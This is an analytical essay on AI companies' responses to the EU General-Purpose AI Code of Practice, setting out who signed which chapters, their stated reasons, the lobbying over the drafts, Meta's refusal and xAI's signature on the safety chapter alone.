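The table compares the first list with the European Commission's list of September 2026. The sorting by kind is approximate because small companies often reveal little about whether they train their own models or build on other people's.

| Kind of company | On both lists | Only on the 2025 list | Only on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, which train the most capable models | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | – | – |
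| Other model makers | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Fastweb, IBM, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer | – | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA |
| Companies that may not train general-purpose models | Dweve, Open Hippo | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing | AI Studio Delta |

Eighteen companies are on both lists, eight dropped off and three joined. The other model makers include Aleph Alpha, a German start-up that sells to companies and governments; Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator; and Bria AI and Black Forest Labs, which make image generators.

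The additions mostly came before the cuts. At some point between the two lists, the European Commission's page had 28 names, because Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA, a French open-source software company, had joined and nobody had left. "Re-inventa" had replaced Re-AuditIA, probably because the firm changed its name. The Commission had cut the list to 21 by 1 August 2026, the day before it gained the power to impose fines.

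It gave no reason there for the cuts. Some of the eight may have withdrawn, and others may have asked the Commission not to list them. But it would be a strange coincidence if eight small firms, none of them a known model maker, had all made one of those choices within a year. More likely, the Commission reviewed the list and removed them. Around the same time, the signatories set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work on applying the Code consistently. This may have prompted the Office to check who the signatories were. That is only a guess, and the eligibility rule counts against it, since the Commission allows any "potential future provider" to sign, even a firm with no model.

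Such firms are unlikely to have signed for regulatory relief. A company that provides no general-purpose model has no duties under Chapter V for the Commission to make easier to meet. But signing required little more than filling in a form, and it put the company on an official EU list beside Google and Microsoft. These firms, though the least important signatories, are the clearest case of signing for reputation.

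### How many of the most advanced developers signed

The share of systemic-risk providers that signed is a better measure than the total number of signatories, because these providers have the most duties and gain the most from an easier way to meet them. Companies seldom disclose how much computing they use, so any count of these providers relies on estimates. By mid-2025, nine Western companies had probably trained a model with more than 10^25 operations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six of the nine signed the whole Code, and seven signed the Safety and Security chapter.

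Nvidia mainly sells chips, but in 2024 it released Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters that it had trained on 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this model took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold.

The share is lower if we include Chinese developers. DeepSeek, the best known of them in Europe, was probably below the threshold when the Code came out. Its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu may have crossed it. If all three had, only half of the twelve developers above the threshold signed in full.

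So the Commission won over about two-thirds of the leading Western developers and none of the Chinese ones.

### The reasons they gave

Mistral AI, the French developer, was the first leading company to commit. OpenAI followed on 11 July, the day after the Code came out, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* is largely about business. The company said EU countries were among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. It used the announcement to launch the European part of OpenAI for Countries, its programme for working with governments on AI infrastructure, and said it had applied to join consortiums for the EU's planned "AI gigafactories". It also offered to help governments raise funds for start-ups. OpenAI wrote that signing reinforced safety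 measures it already had, including its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests and releases risky models, and its use of outside experts to attack its models before release.

Anthropic made a similar case but focused more on safety and less on sales. It said the safety frameworks that signatories must write built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, published almost two years earlier. It mainly asked for flexibility. It had revised its policy several times after seeing how it worked in practice, and it argued that the industry was still learning how to assess some of the risks in the Code. Anthropic also named European customers, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the European Parliament, which uses Anthropic's models to make its archives more accessible.

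Microsoft waited longer. On 18 July its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that it would probably sign but needed to read the documents first, and he welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement", according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). On 31 July Nanna-Louise Linde, who runs the company's European government affairs, confirmed the decision to sign. In a post quoted by CIO Dive (2025), she said Microsoft was signing to build trust in its models, support European AI and demonstrate its record of complying with EU law. She added that the Act "would benefit from simplification".

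Google was the least enthusiastic. GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reports that in February Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the draft a step in the wrong direction. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had objected to the draft's rules on copyright and outside testing, according to Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli. Walker still warned in July, in Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

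Google nevertheless signed every chapter (MLex, *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models*, 2025). It could have left out the Copyright chapter, as xAI did, and kept the benefits of the other two. Either the chapter would burden Google less than its complaints implied, or the company thought a partial signature would look bad.

### Did relief persuade them?

None of these four companies mentioned smaller fines or fewer requests for information. But a press article, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), reported an expectation that signatories would face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The companies' silence proves little, because no company would want to announce that it had signed to be fined less.

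OpenAI provided better evidence by agreeing to sign only if the AI Board approved the current version of the Code. It could have earned goodwill from customers without that approval, but it could not rely on the Code to show compliance with the Act until the Code passed its official assessment. This suggests that OpenAI cared about the legal benefit. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the condition also protected the company against late changes to the text.

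OpenAI and Anthropic both stressed that they already did much of what the Code requires. An article that Tech Policy Press published hours before the Code came out made the same point about the Act's rules and the industry in general. *K*, the cost of new commitments, was therefore small for these companies, as we would expect from Barrett's work on treaties. But a small *K* only partly explains why they signed, because a company that already tests its models carefully still needs a reason to turn its habits into promises that a regulator can check. The argument that *K* was small is also much stronger for safety than for copyright, which neither company mentioned in its announcement.

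Reputation and access to European customers could be the missing reason. OpenAI was courting governments as buyers and partners, and Microsoft put trust first. The order of the announcements is consistent with this. Google began its statement by noting that it was joining other companies, "including U.S. model providers", and Microsoft made its announcement the next day. MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) dates Aleph Alpha's commitment to 29 July, so three announcements came in three days. Some of this rush is due to the Commission's request that existing providers sign before 1 August.

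Most plausibly, signing was a small burden for most of these companies, and they expected several modest benefits, including relief. Their signatures alone don't show how much the prospect of relief influenced them. Signing also didn't spare companies from attention. In April 2026 a Commission spokesman brought up Anthropic's commitment to the Code while discussing cybersecurity models the company had not released in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*.

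### Lobbying over the drafts

Companies may also have signed because they had first got the text weakened. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused American companies of weakening it ten days before the final version came out. Paul Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. They wrote that the Commission had given a few American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. In their view, some people in the EU had made the signatures of big technology companies "the currency of the Code's success", which let companies dilute the Code by threatening not to sign.

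If they are right, we can't treat the Code as a fixed offer that companies weighed up, because the Commission needed signatures to show that its approach worked, and the companies knew it.

Campaigners had complained about access before. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, accused big technology companies of using their influence to weaken the Code. According to the report, as quoted by Euronews (2025), civil society groups, publishers and small businesses could take part in workshops mostly through "emoji-based upvoting of questions and comments" on an online platform.

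There is some evidence that the drafts got softer. In March 2025 a group of EU lawmakers protested that the third draft made some model tests voluntary, and warned that AI companies with extreme political positions might then distort European elections. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have something to do with the change. In Google's statement, Walker wrote that the final Code "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than where it began", which suggests the changes made it easier for Google to sign.

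American business groups made the opposite complaint. Heiber and Torres (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the first draft went beyond the Act, put a disproportionate burden on American companies and threatened their intellectual property. The two complaints are compatible, because the drafters could soften the Code and still leave it more demanding than the Act itself. The final version kept free access for outside evaluators and fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. Oueslati later gave the Code some credit. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, contrast its extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks with how little the Act covers misuse. They still warn that providers' freedom under the Act and their role in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents.

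The Commission's public defence dealt mostly with timing. An official told Euronews (2025) in May that the Code was late because the Commission had received requests to extend the consultations. The official also said that American companies were as engaged as before the change of administration in Washington. Neither point answers the complaint about private access.

Lobbying probably made the Code acceptable to more companies, but it can't explain why some signed and others didn't, since they were all deciding on the same final text. Meta also lobbied, but it refused to sign.

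Nemitz and Oueslati also describe a habit they call "complain, then comply". Google once claimed it could not cope with requests to remove search results under Europe's right to be forgotten, but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Its course from February to July 2025 looks similar. A company's protests during drafting are therefore weak evidence of how burdensome the commitments will be for it.

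They give another reason to sign, which the Commission never advertised. They argue that if someone harmed by an AI model sues its developer in the United States, the court might treat a failure to follow the Code as evidence of negligence. None of the four companies mentioned this, and it is uncertain whether American judges would accept the argument.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government opposed the Code while the experts were still writing it. In April 2025 its Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter, which several European governments also received, against adopting the Code in its current form. According to a person who described the unpublished letter to Bloomberg (*US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, 2025), it called the Code excessively burdensome. It also asked the EU to pause the rollout of the entire AI Act until it had dealt with American concerns. President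 Trump had already described EU technology rules as "a form of taxation".

The Commission went ahead, and six large American companies signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nemitz and Oueslati had written that some American companies were refusing to sign in order to show support for their government. These six passed up that chance, which might suggest they valued the benefits in Europe more than favour at home.

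But signing may not have hurt their standing with the White House much. On 30 July Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, called it "unfortunate" that American companies were being forced to sign to get into the European market (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*). He treated the companies as victims of the EU, so a company could sign without appearing to defy him.

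He was wrong about the law, since companies can sell models in the EU without signing, but the Commission's warning of extra questions did put pressure on them. A former EU policymaker strongly disputed his view that the signatures were a last-minute tactic to rescue an inadequate law, according to Bertuzzi.

### The developers that stayed away

Apart from Meta, the most conspicuous absentees are Chinese. Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that have not signed, and neither they nor ByteDance, Tencent or Zhipu have appeared on the Commission's list. Nvidia and Apple, two large American companies that train their own models, are also missing. Any of these companies could in theory have signed privately, but it would have given up the publicity that is one of the main reasons to sign.

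Several of these companies let anyone download their models. A developer that gives a model away has no European customers for it to reassure, so it earns less from a good reputation in Europe. This can't fully explain why these companies didn't sign, because Mistral AI, IBM and Pleias also release models openly and did sign. But Mistral and IBM sell services to European businesses and governments, and Pleias is French.

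Open release also reduces what the Commission can offer in return for signing. DeepSeek publishes its main models under a permissive licence. Below the systemic-risk threshold, the exemption for open models leaves such a company with only one duty that the Code covers, the copyright policy. Signing the Transparency chapter would commit it to paperwork that the law does not require. Relief would therefore bring it little benefit, even if the AI Office enforced the Act strictly.

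Larger Chinese models don't qualify for the exemption, so their developers should have more to gain from signing. But they may not expect to be fined. The AI Office would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, and it has no practical way to recall a model that people have already downloaded. In January 2025, when Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing the data. A developer that takes this view of EU law gains nothing from the simpler way to show compliance that the Code offers.

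Under the joining condition, the inducement fails completely for a company that expects no enforcement. *F*, the fall in expected fines and scrutiny, is zero. So is *A*, the saving in compliance cost, because the company wouldn't write a report on alternative adequate means even if it stayed out. Only reputation could outweigh the cost of the commitments. In the invented example of a large company, reputation was worth $5 million and the new commitments cost $23 million, so signing would lose it $18 million. The true loss would be larger, because a company that ignores the Act would also have to start paying for everything the Act itself requires if it signed.

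Chinese companies may have reasons to stay out besides not fearing enforcement. They may be unwilling to send a foreign government reports on their unreleased models or to let outside evaluators in, and they may worry about how their own government would react. They also have less business with European banks and public bodies than Microsoft or OpenAI do. The theories about threats and about reputation both predict that Chinese companies would stay out, so their absence doesn't help us choose between the two theories.

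Companies that are unsure about signing also have little reason to hurry, because the Code stays open for signature on much the same terms. A developer that expects no enforcement can wait until the AI Office contacts it, then sign if the threat of enforcement looks real.

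## Meta's refusal

Meta was the only leading Western developer that publicly rejected the whole Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. In the post, which ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* quotes at length, he objected that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He didn't identify any of these uncertainties or measures.

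The refusal was no great surprise. At a Meta event in Brussels in February, Kaplan had called the draft "unworkable and infeasible", according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is infeasible*.

Kaplan also wrote that Meta shared the concerns of more than 40 large European companies that had asked the Commission to "stop the clock". Their letter of 3 July proposed delaying some of the Act's obligations, including those on general-purpose models, by two years, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission refused a general pause.

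The letter supports Meta less than Kaplan implied, because a company could want more time and still sign the Code, as Mistral AI did. heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* lists Mistral among the letter's signatories. The version of Kaplan's post in TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* also names Siemens as a signatory. But according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, Siemens's chief executive had refused to sign the letter because he thought it did not go far enough. Kaplan may have been thinking of Siemens Energy, a separate company that signed the letter.

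### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan did not name any measures, so the fairest test of his claim is to check the parts of the Safety and Security chapter that look most likely to exceed the law. The table compares three of them with Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models.

| | Article 55 of the Act | Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | The provider must evaluate it with "protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing | Independent outside evaluators must test it too, with some exceptions |
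| Looking ahead | The provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far |
| Deadlines before release | None | The company must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before release, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model |

Kaplan's case is strongest on outside testing. Article 55 does not require a provider to use outside testers, and recital 114 of the Act mentions "internal or independent external testing", which leaves the choice open. The chapter mostly removes that choice. Google's parent company had also objected to outside testing in the draft.

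The forecasting requirement is easier to defend as a reading of the Act, because a company can hardly manage the risks of its next model if it has no idea when that model will arrive. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also lets companies give their estimates as ranges or probabilities. But a signatory still has to tell a regulator how fast it expects its unreleased models to improve, which many companies would rather keep private.

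The deadlines are new too, but modest. A company that tests its models properly will have a framework ready two weeks before release anyway.

So the chapter contains things that the Act does not, though "far beyond" overstates how far these three go. According to an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", which is a different comparison. That can be true even if the chapter only spells out the law, because the law may require more than companies were doing.

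The Commission says the Code adds no obligations, since nobody has to sign it. The independent experts who drafted the chapter agreed and called it "a way of complying". One of the chapter's recitals provides for companies that reach equal or better safety by more efficient methods, and describes those methods as "meriting consideration for wider adoption".

This answer is legally correct, but signatories do take on the extra measures. The gap analysis that the Commission suggests would also compare other companies against those measures.

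Lawyers disagree more about how close the Code comes to binding non-signatories in practice than about whether it binds them. Mätzler, a partner at Prighter, a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right about what the Office expects, Meta has a point, because the Act requires companies to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not with the Code's chapters.

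That attitude would also be hard to reconcile with the Code's legal status. Following the Code creates no presumption that a company complies with the AI Act, so departing from it shouldn't create a presumption that it doesn't. The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter, but it would need a suitable case, such as a challenge by a company, plausibly Meta, that the Commission had fined for doing all its testing in-house.

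Kaplan's other reason, legal uncertainty, also has some basis. Signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose and in line with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". They also agree to keep their safety frameworks "at least state-of-the-art". A signatory therefore can't be sure what it will have to do in two years. But a company outside the Code has to guess which other methods the Commission will accept, so refusing is more predictable than signing only if the company expects the Commission to ask it few questions.

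### What set Meta apart in 2025

Meta gave one other explanation in February 2025, when Kaplan complained that the draft put "unnecessary hurdles" in the way of Western open-source models. At the time, Meta let anyone download the weights of its best models, called Llama. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

Open release makes the safety chapter harder to comply with. Signatories commit to monitoring a model after release and to adding safeguards if its risks prove unacceptable. OpenAI can do this because its customers use its best models on servers it controls. Meta couldn't see what people did with their copies of Llama or take the copies back. But Mistral AI also releases weights and signed the whole Code, so openness made signing harder but not impossible.

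The other explanations are inferences, and Meta has not confirmed any of them.

One possible explanation is that Meta was already in several disputes with the Commission. The Commission had fined it nearly €800 million in November 2024 over its classified-advertising service, and another €200 million in April 2025 for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. Meta might therefore have put little value on a promise of "increased trust", and might have hesitated to give the same institution a list of precise commitments. Google's case weakens this explanation, because it signed every chapter even though the Commission had fined it more than €8 billion since 2017.

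The timetable probably mattered more. The Act gives older models extra time to comply, so all of the Llama models had until August 2027, and Meta did not release its next flagship until April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties took effect. In July 2025 it therefore needed a way to show compliance almost immediately, while Meta could wait months before deciding how to do so.

Meta also had less to gain from the reputation that comes with signing, because it made nearly all its money from advertising and gave its models away.

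Copyright may be part of the reason Meta refused, but it can't alone explain why Meta rejected the whole Code, because Meta could have signed only the other two chapters. The Copyright chapter could be costly for a company that trains on as much data as Meta does, and American authors had sued Meta for training Llama on pirated books.

Finally, Meta may have refused for political reasons, either to please Washington or to help weaken the Act. Its later conduct does not fit the first motive well. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta was the last major American developer that had not submitted its AI to federal review, and that the Trump administration was pressing it to do so. This looks more like a general reluctance to let governments examine its models than an attempt to please Washington.

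### Why open models are not exempt

The Act's exemption for open-source models did not cover Llama, which made Meta's position much harder. The exemption lifts documentation requirements, on the reasoning that people who can download and inspect a model need less paperwork about it. It does not lift the requirements on copyright and training data, which people can learn little about from the weights.

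That reasoning does not apply to models with systemic risk. The extra duties for those models are meant to prevent harm, and letting people inspect a model does not stop anyone from misusing it. Open release can increase the danger, because users can remove the safeguards. The exemption therefore does not cover models with systemic risk. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Its training took nearly 4 × 10^25 operations, about four times the systemic-risk threshold.

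To qualify for the exemption, a model must also have a truly free licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, as summarised by the marketing news site PPC Land, a licence that makes commercial users pay disqualifies a model. So does collecting personal data in exchange for access, unless the developer does so purely for security. Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, so even the smaller Llama models probably fell outside the exemption. The Commission published these guidelines on the day Kaplan announced the refusal, probably by coincidence. Under them, Meta could expect little from the exemption.

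In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its best model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally doesn't open its most powerful models because of "both safety and capabilities". In the Next Web article *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, Constantin (2026) argued that the Act's exemption is designed for this kind of split between open and closed models.

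Muse Spark Open probably does not benefit. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. If other developers have to pay, the model fails the Commission's test.

It may also be over the systemic-risk threshold. The model uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so its training would cross 10^25 operations after about 40 trillion tokens. Meta has reported using more than 10 trillion tokens each of text, images and video, and audio for the original Muse Spark. If the open version trained on similar data, it could be above or below the threshold. Glimmer, a smaller model that Meta released in August 2026 under a standard open-source licence, is much more likely to qualify for the exemption.

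### Has refusing kept Meta's AI out of Europe?

Meta had blamed EU rules for delays before it rejected the Code in July 2025. In 2024 it announced that it would withhold its image-processing Llama models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. In February 2025 one of its policy directors blamed strict regulation for the late arrival of its smart glasses in Europe, according to GZERO Media. If refusing the Code had made things worse for Meta, we would expect longer delays after the refusal.

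There is little sign of them. Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's rebuilt AI division, came out on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a document every provider must publish, gives the same date for the model's entry to the EU market. Meta placed an image generator, Muse Image, on the EU market on 7 July.

There is less evidence on two later models, Muse Spark 1.3, released on 2 September, and Muse Wonder, released on 12 October. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) and *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) discussed what the Act would require of Meta if it published the models' weights, but neither reported a delay in Europe. However, Muse Wonder's release was limited at first. Developers could use it through Meta's API and coding tool, and Meta planned to add it to the paid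 version of the Muse agent, an assistant that can book trips or shop for its user.

The agent came out in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in the EU on 7 December (Faisal (2026), in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*). The Code is unlikely to have caused this delay. British users, who live outside the EU, got the agent only two weeks before EU users did, so at most two weeks of the three-month gap were specific to the EU. The agent also runs on Muse Spark, a model that Meta had already put on the EU market in April. The Commission confirmed to the Cyprus News Agency that Meta had told it about the launch in advance (Κωστάκη (2026), in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*).

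Signing was no guarantee of a quick release either, as Anthropic's delay in bringing its cybersecurity models to the EU showed.

### How Meta complies without the Code

Meta does not appear to have explained publicly which alternative adequate means of compliance it relies on. It may have reported them to the AI Office, but such reports are confidential.

According to Meta's published documents, it tested Muse Spark Open against its own Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which sets risk thresholds that a model must meet before release. The Code's safety chapter takes the same basic approach, so Meta might already do much of what the chapter requires. But Meta has not presented the framework as its way of complying with the Act, and applying its own thresholds does not commit it to outside testing or to the Code's deadlines.

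The training summary for Muse Spark reveals more about copyright. On the official form, Meta answered "No" when asked whether it had signed the Code. When asked what it does to respect rights holders who refuse to let others mine their work, Meta described no measures in the answer itself. It wrote that its policy is to provide information about its web crawlers on a page for developers, which it may update.

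AIAL, a laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, graded the document C for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Its *Muse Spark* (2026) takes off points because the document sends readers to other pages for key information. Refusing the Code may not be the cause, since the laboratory found vague and incomplete answers across the 80 summaries it examined. But the document suggests how little work a company can try to get away with outside the Code. In the joining condition, *A* is the compliance cost that a company saves by signing. If a sentence and a link are enough to satisfy the AI Office on copyright, *A* is close to zero on that subject.

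### What the refusal says about the inducement

The most informative aspect of Meta's refusal is how long it lasted. By late 2026, most of the circumstances that had set the company apart were gone. Its best models were closed, so it could monitor and change them as easily as its competitors could change theirs. It was selling access to them, which gave it customers to reassure. It had no extra time to bring new models into compliance, and since August the Commission had been able to fine it. Each of these changes should have made signing more attractive, yet in September Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories.

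Meta's refusal is the hardest case for the theory that companies join voluntary schemes because they fear regulation. Meta earns nearly a quarter of its revenue in Europe, including countries outside the EU, so it can't ignore EU law as a Chinese developer with no European assets might. It also doesn't refuse EU codes on principle, since in 2026 it signed one on labelling AI-generated content. It must have expected little enforcement, thought the commitments more burdensome than they look from outside, or seen some value in continuing to refuse. Signing would also have been embarrassing after such a public rejection.

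Meta does make commitments to the Commission when it has a specific reason to. In November 2026 the Commission was ready to accept commitments from it in an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The case concerned how easily users can report illegal content, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). Such commitments can end an open case, whereas signing the Code would only have made a future case somewhat less likely or less expensive.

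The Commission's offer is a small benefit for a company of Meta's size. In the invented example of a company as large as Meta, a realistic fine was about $490 million, so lowering the chance of a fine by one percentage point was worth about $5 million. Meta paid $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, largely to recruit Wang. Almost any strategic or political consideration could outweigh a benefit that small relative to Meta's spending.

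The refusal therefore shows that the inducement was too small for Meta, but not by how much. Nobody outside the company knows what it thought the commitments would cost, so we can't tell whether slightly better terms would have persuaded it to sign or whether no realistic offer would have. The refusal is also weak evidence about smaller companies, for which the saving in legal work could matter more.

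The Commission could not have made signing much more attractive, because the Act sets the maximum fine and reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. It could still make staying out more burdensome by pressing companies like Meta to explain how they comply and fining them if they could not.

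## xAI's signature on one chapter of three

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, found a middle course between signing and refusing. On 17 July 2025 the Commission confirmed that companies could sign the Code chapter by chapter, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers told they can opt out* (2025). Two weeks later, on 31 July, xAI announced in a post on X that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter.

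Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes xAI's reasons. The company wrote that it "supports AI safety" and that one portion of the Act and the Code promotes safety. It called requirements in the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as an over-reach. It gave no examples. It didn't reply when Reuters asked whether it would sign the other two chapters.

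xAI was complaining about the Act as well as the Code, which makes this an odd reason to turn down two chapters. The Act binds xAI either way, so refusing the chapters helps only to the extent that they add something to the law.

### What the Transparency chapter adds

The chapter has three measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. Measure 1.1 commits signatories to document each model and archive old versions of the record. Measure 1.2 commits them to publish contact details for requests, answer the AI Office by the deadline it sets, and answer customers within the 14-day limit. Measure 1.3 commits them to keep the records accurate and protect them from unintended changes.

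The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* lists what to record and who may see each item. Some examples:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Kinds of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the company obtained and selected its data | Yes | Yes | No |
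| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

Officials see the items meant for them only if they ask, and they must state a legal basis for the request and keep the answers confidential. Annexes to the Act already require most of the information on the form, and a signatory can record it in another format. The chapter therefore adds little work for a company that intends to obey the law.

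xAI's behaviour in California suggests that it objects to disclosure more strongly than these modest demands would explain. A state law known as AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data from January 2026. On 29 December 2025 xAI sued to block it, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets in breach of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in breach of the First. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, calls the law "modest on its face".

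In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continues. It found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both signed the whole EU Code, were meanwhile working to comply with the California law, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, a policy group critical of xAI's case.

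But the same objection applies poorly to the Transparency chapter. California requires the information to be published, whereas the EU form goes to officials, who must keep it secret, and in part to customers. The closest EU equivalent to California's rule is the requirement to publish a summary of training content, which is not in the Code and applies to xAI anyway. By refusing the chapter, xAI mostly avoided promising to keep a standard file on its training data that the AI Office could request item by item.

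### What the Copyright chapter adds

The Copyright chapter, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, has five measures:

- Measure 1.1: write a copyright policy in a single document, keep it current, and make particular people responsible for it. The chapter encourages signatories to publish a summary.
- Measure 1.2: when crawling the web, respect paywalls and skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
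- Measure 1.3: obey robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs. The company must also publish information about its crawlers and give rights holders a way to receive automatic notice of changes.
- Measure 1.4: build proportionate safeguards that stop the model from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and ban infringing uses in the terms of service.
- Measure 1.5: name a contact for rights holders and handle their complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

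The first two should be easy for a company that doesn't rely on pirate sites. Measure 1.3 is probably the hardest for an AI developer to accept, because the developer loses training data from every website that opts out. xAI had a particular reason to worry about this because it was founded in 2023, when many publishers were beginning to block AI crawlers. Its older competitors had had years to collect material that was harder for xAI to get. But xAI belongs to the same group as X, whose posts give it a huge supply of text without crawling anyone else's website.

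Much of this burden comes from the Act, though. Article 53 already requires a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The chapter is more precise. Signatories promise to obey robots.txt, while a company that hasn't signed the chapter can still argue about which signals count as a valid opt-out. Being able to argue this could be worth a lot to a company with weak data practices, but very little to one that already obeys robots.txt.

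Measure 1.4 might be the next most burdensome for xAI, because xAI sells Grok as less restricted than its competitors, and filters on what an image generator may produce work against that selling point. Measure 1.5 is easy to set up, but rights holders can use it to complain that a company has broken its commitments under the chapter, and the company then has to respond. Since complying with the chapter is no defence in a copyright lawsuit, a company facing such lawsuits could reasonably conclude that signing would help its opponents more than itself.

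### Relief on one part only

xAI's choice leaves it dealing with the AI Office in two ways at once. It can rely on the Code for its safety duties, but for transparency and copyright it must use alternative adequate means, as the European Commission notes on its list of signatories.

xAI probably kept the more valuable part of the offer. The duties in Article 55 are vague, and designing a defensible way to meet them takes far more work than filling in a form. The safety chapter even covers some documentation, because the additional technical information that the Act requires for systemic-risk models comes under that chapter's Measure 10.1. For the remaining documentation, xAI could simply complete the Commission's form without signing the Transparency chapter, and present that as its alternative means. Copyright has no equally easy substitute, unless xAI does roughly what the chapter asks.

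### Why only the safety chapter?

Copyright can't be the whole explanation, because xAI also didn't sign the transparency chapter. Given the California lawsuit, the most likely reason is a general dislike of disclosure.

There is some evidence that xAI meant what it said about safety. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for years, and in 2024 he backed a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The chapter xAI signed is also the longest and most demanding of the three, and the company could have signed the Transparency chapter instead if it had only wanted to appear cooperative.

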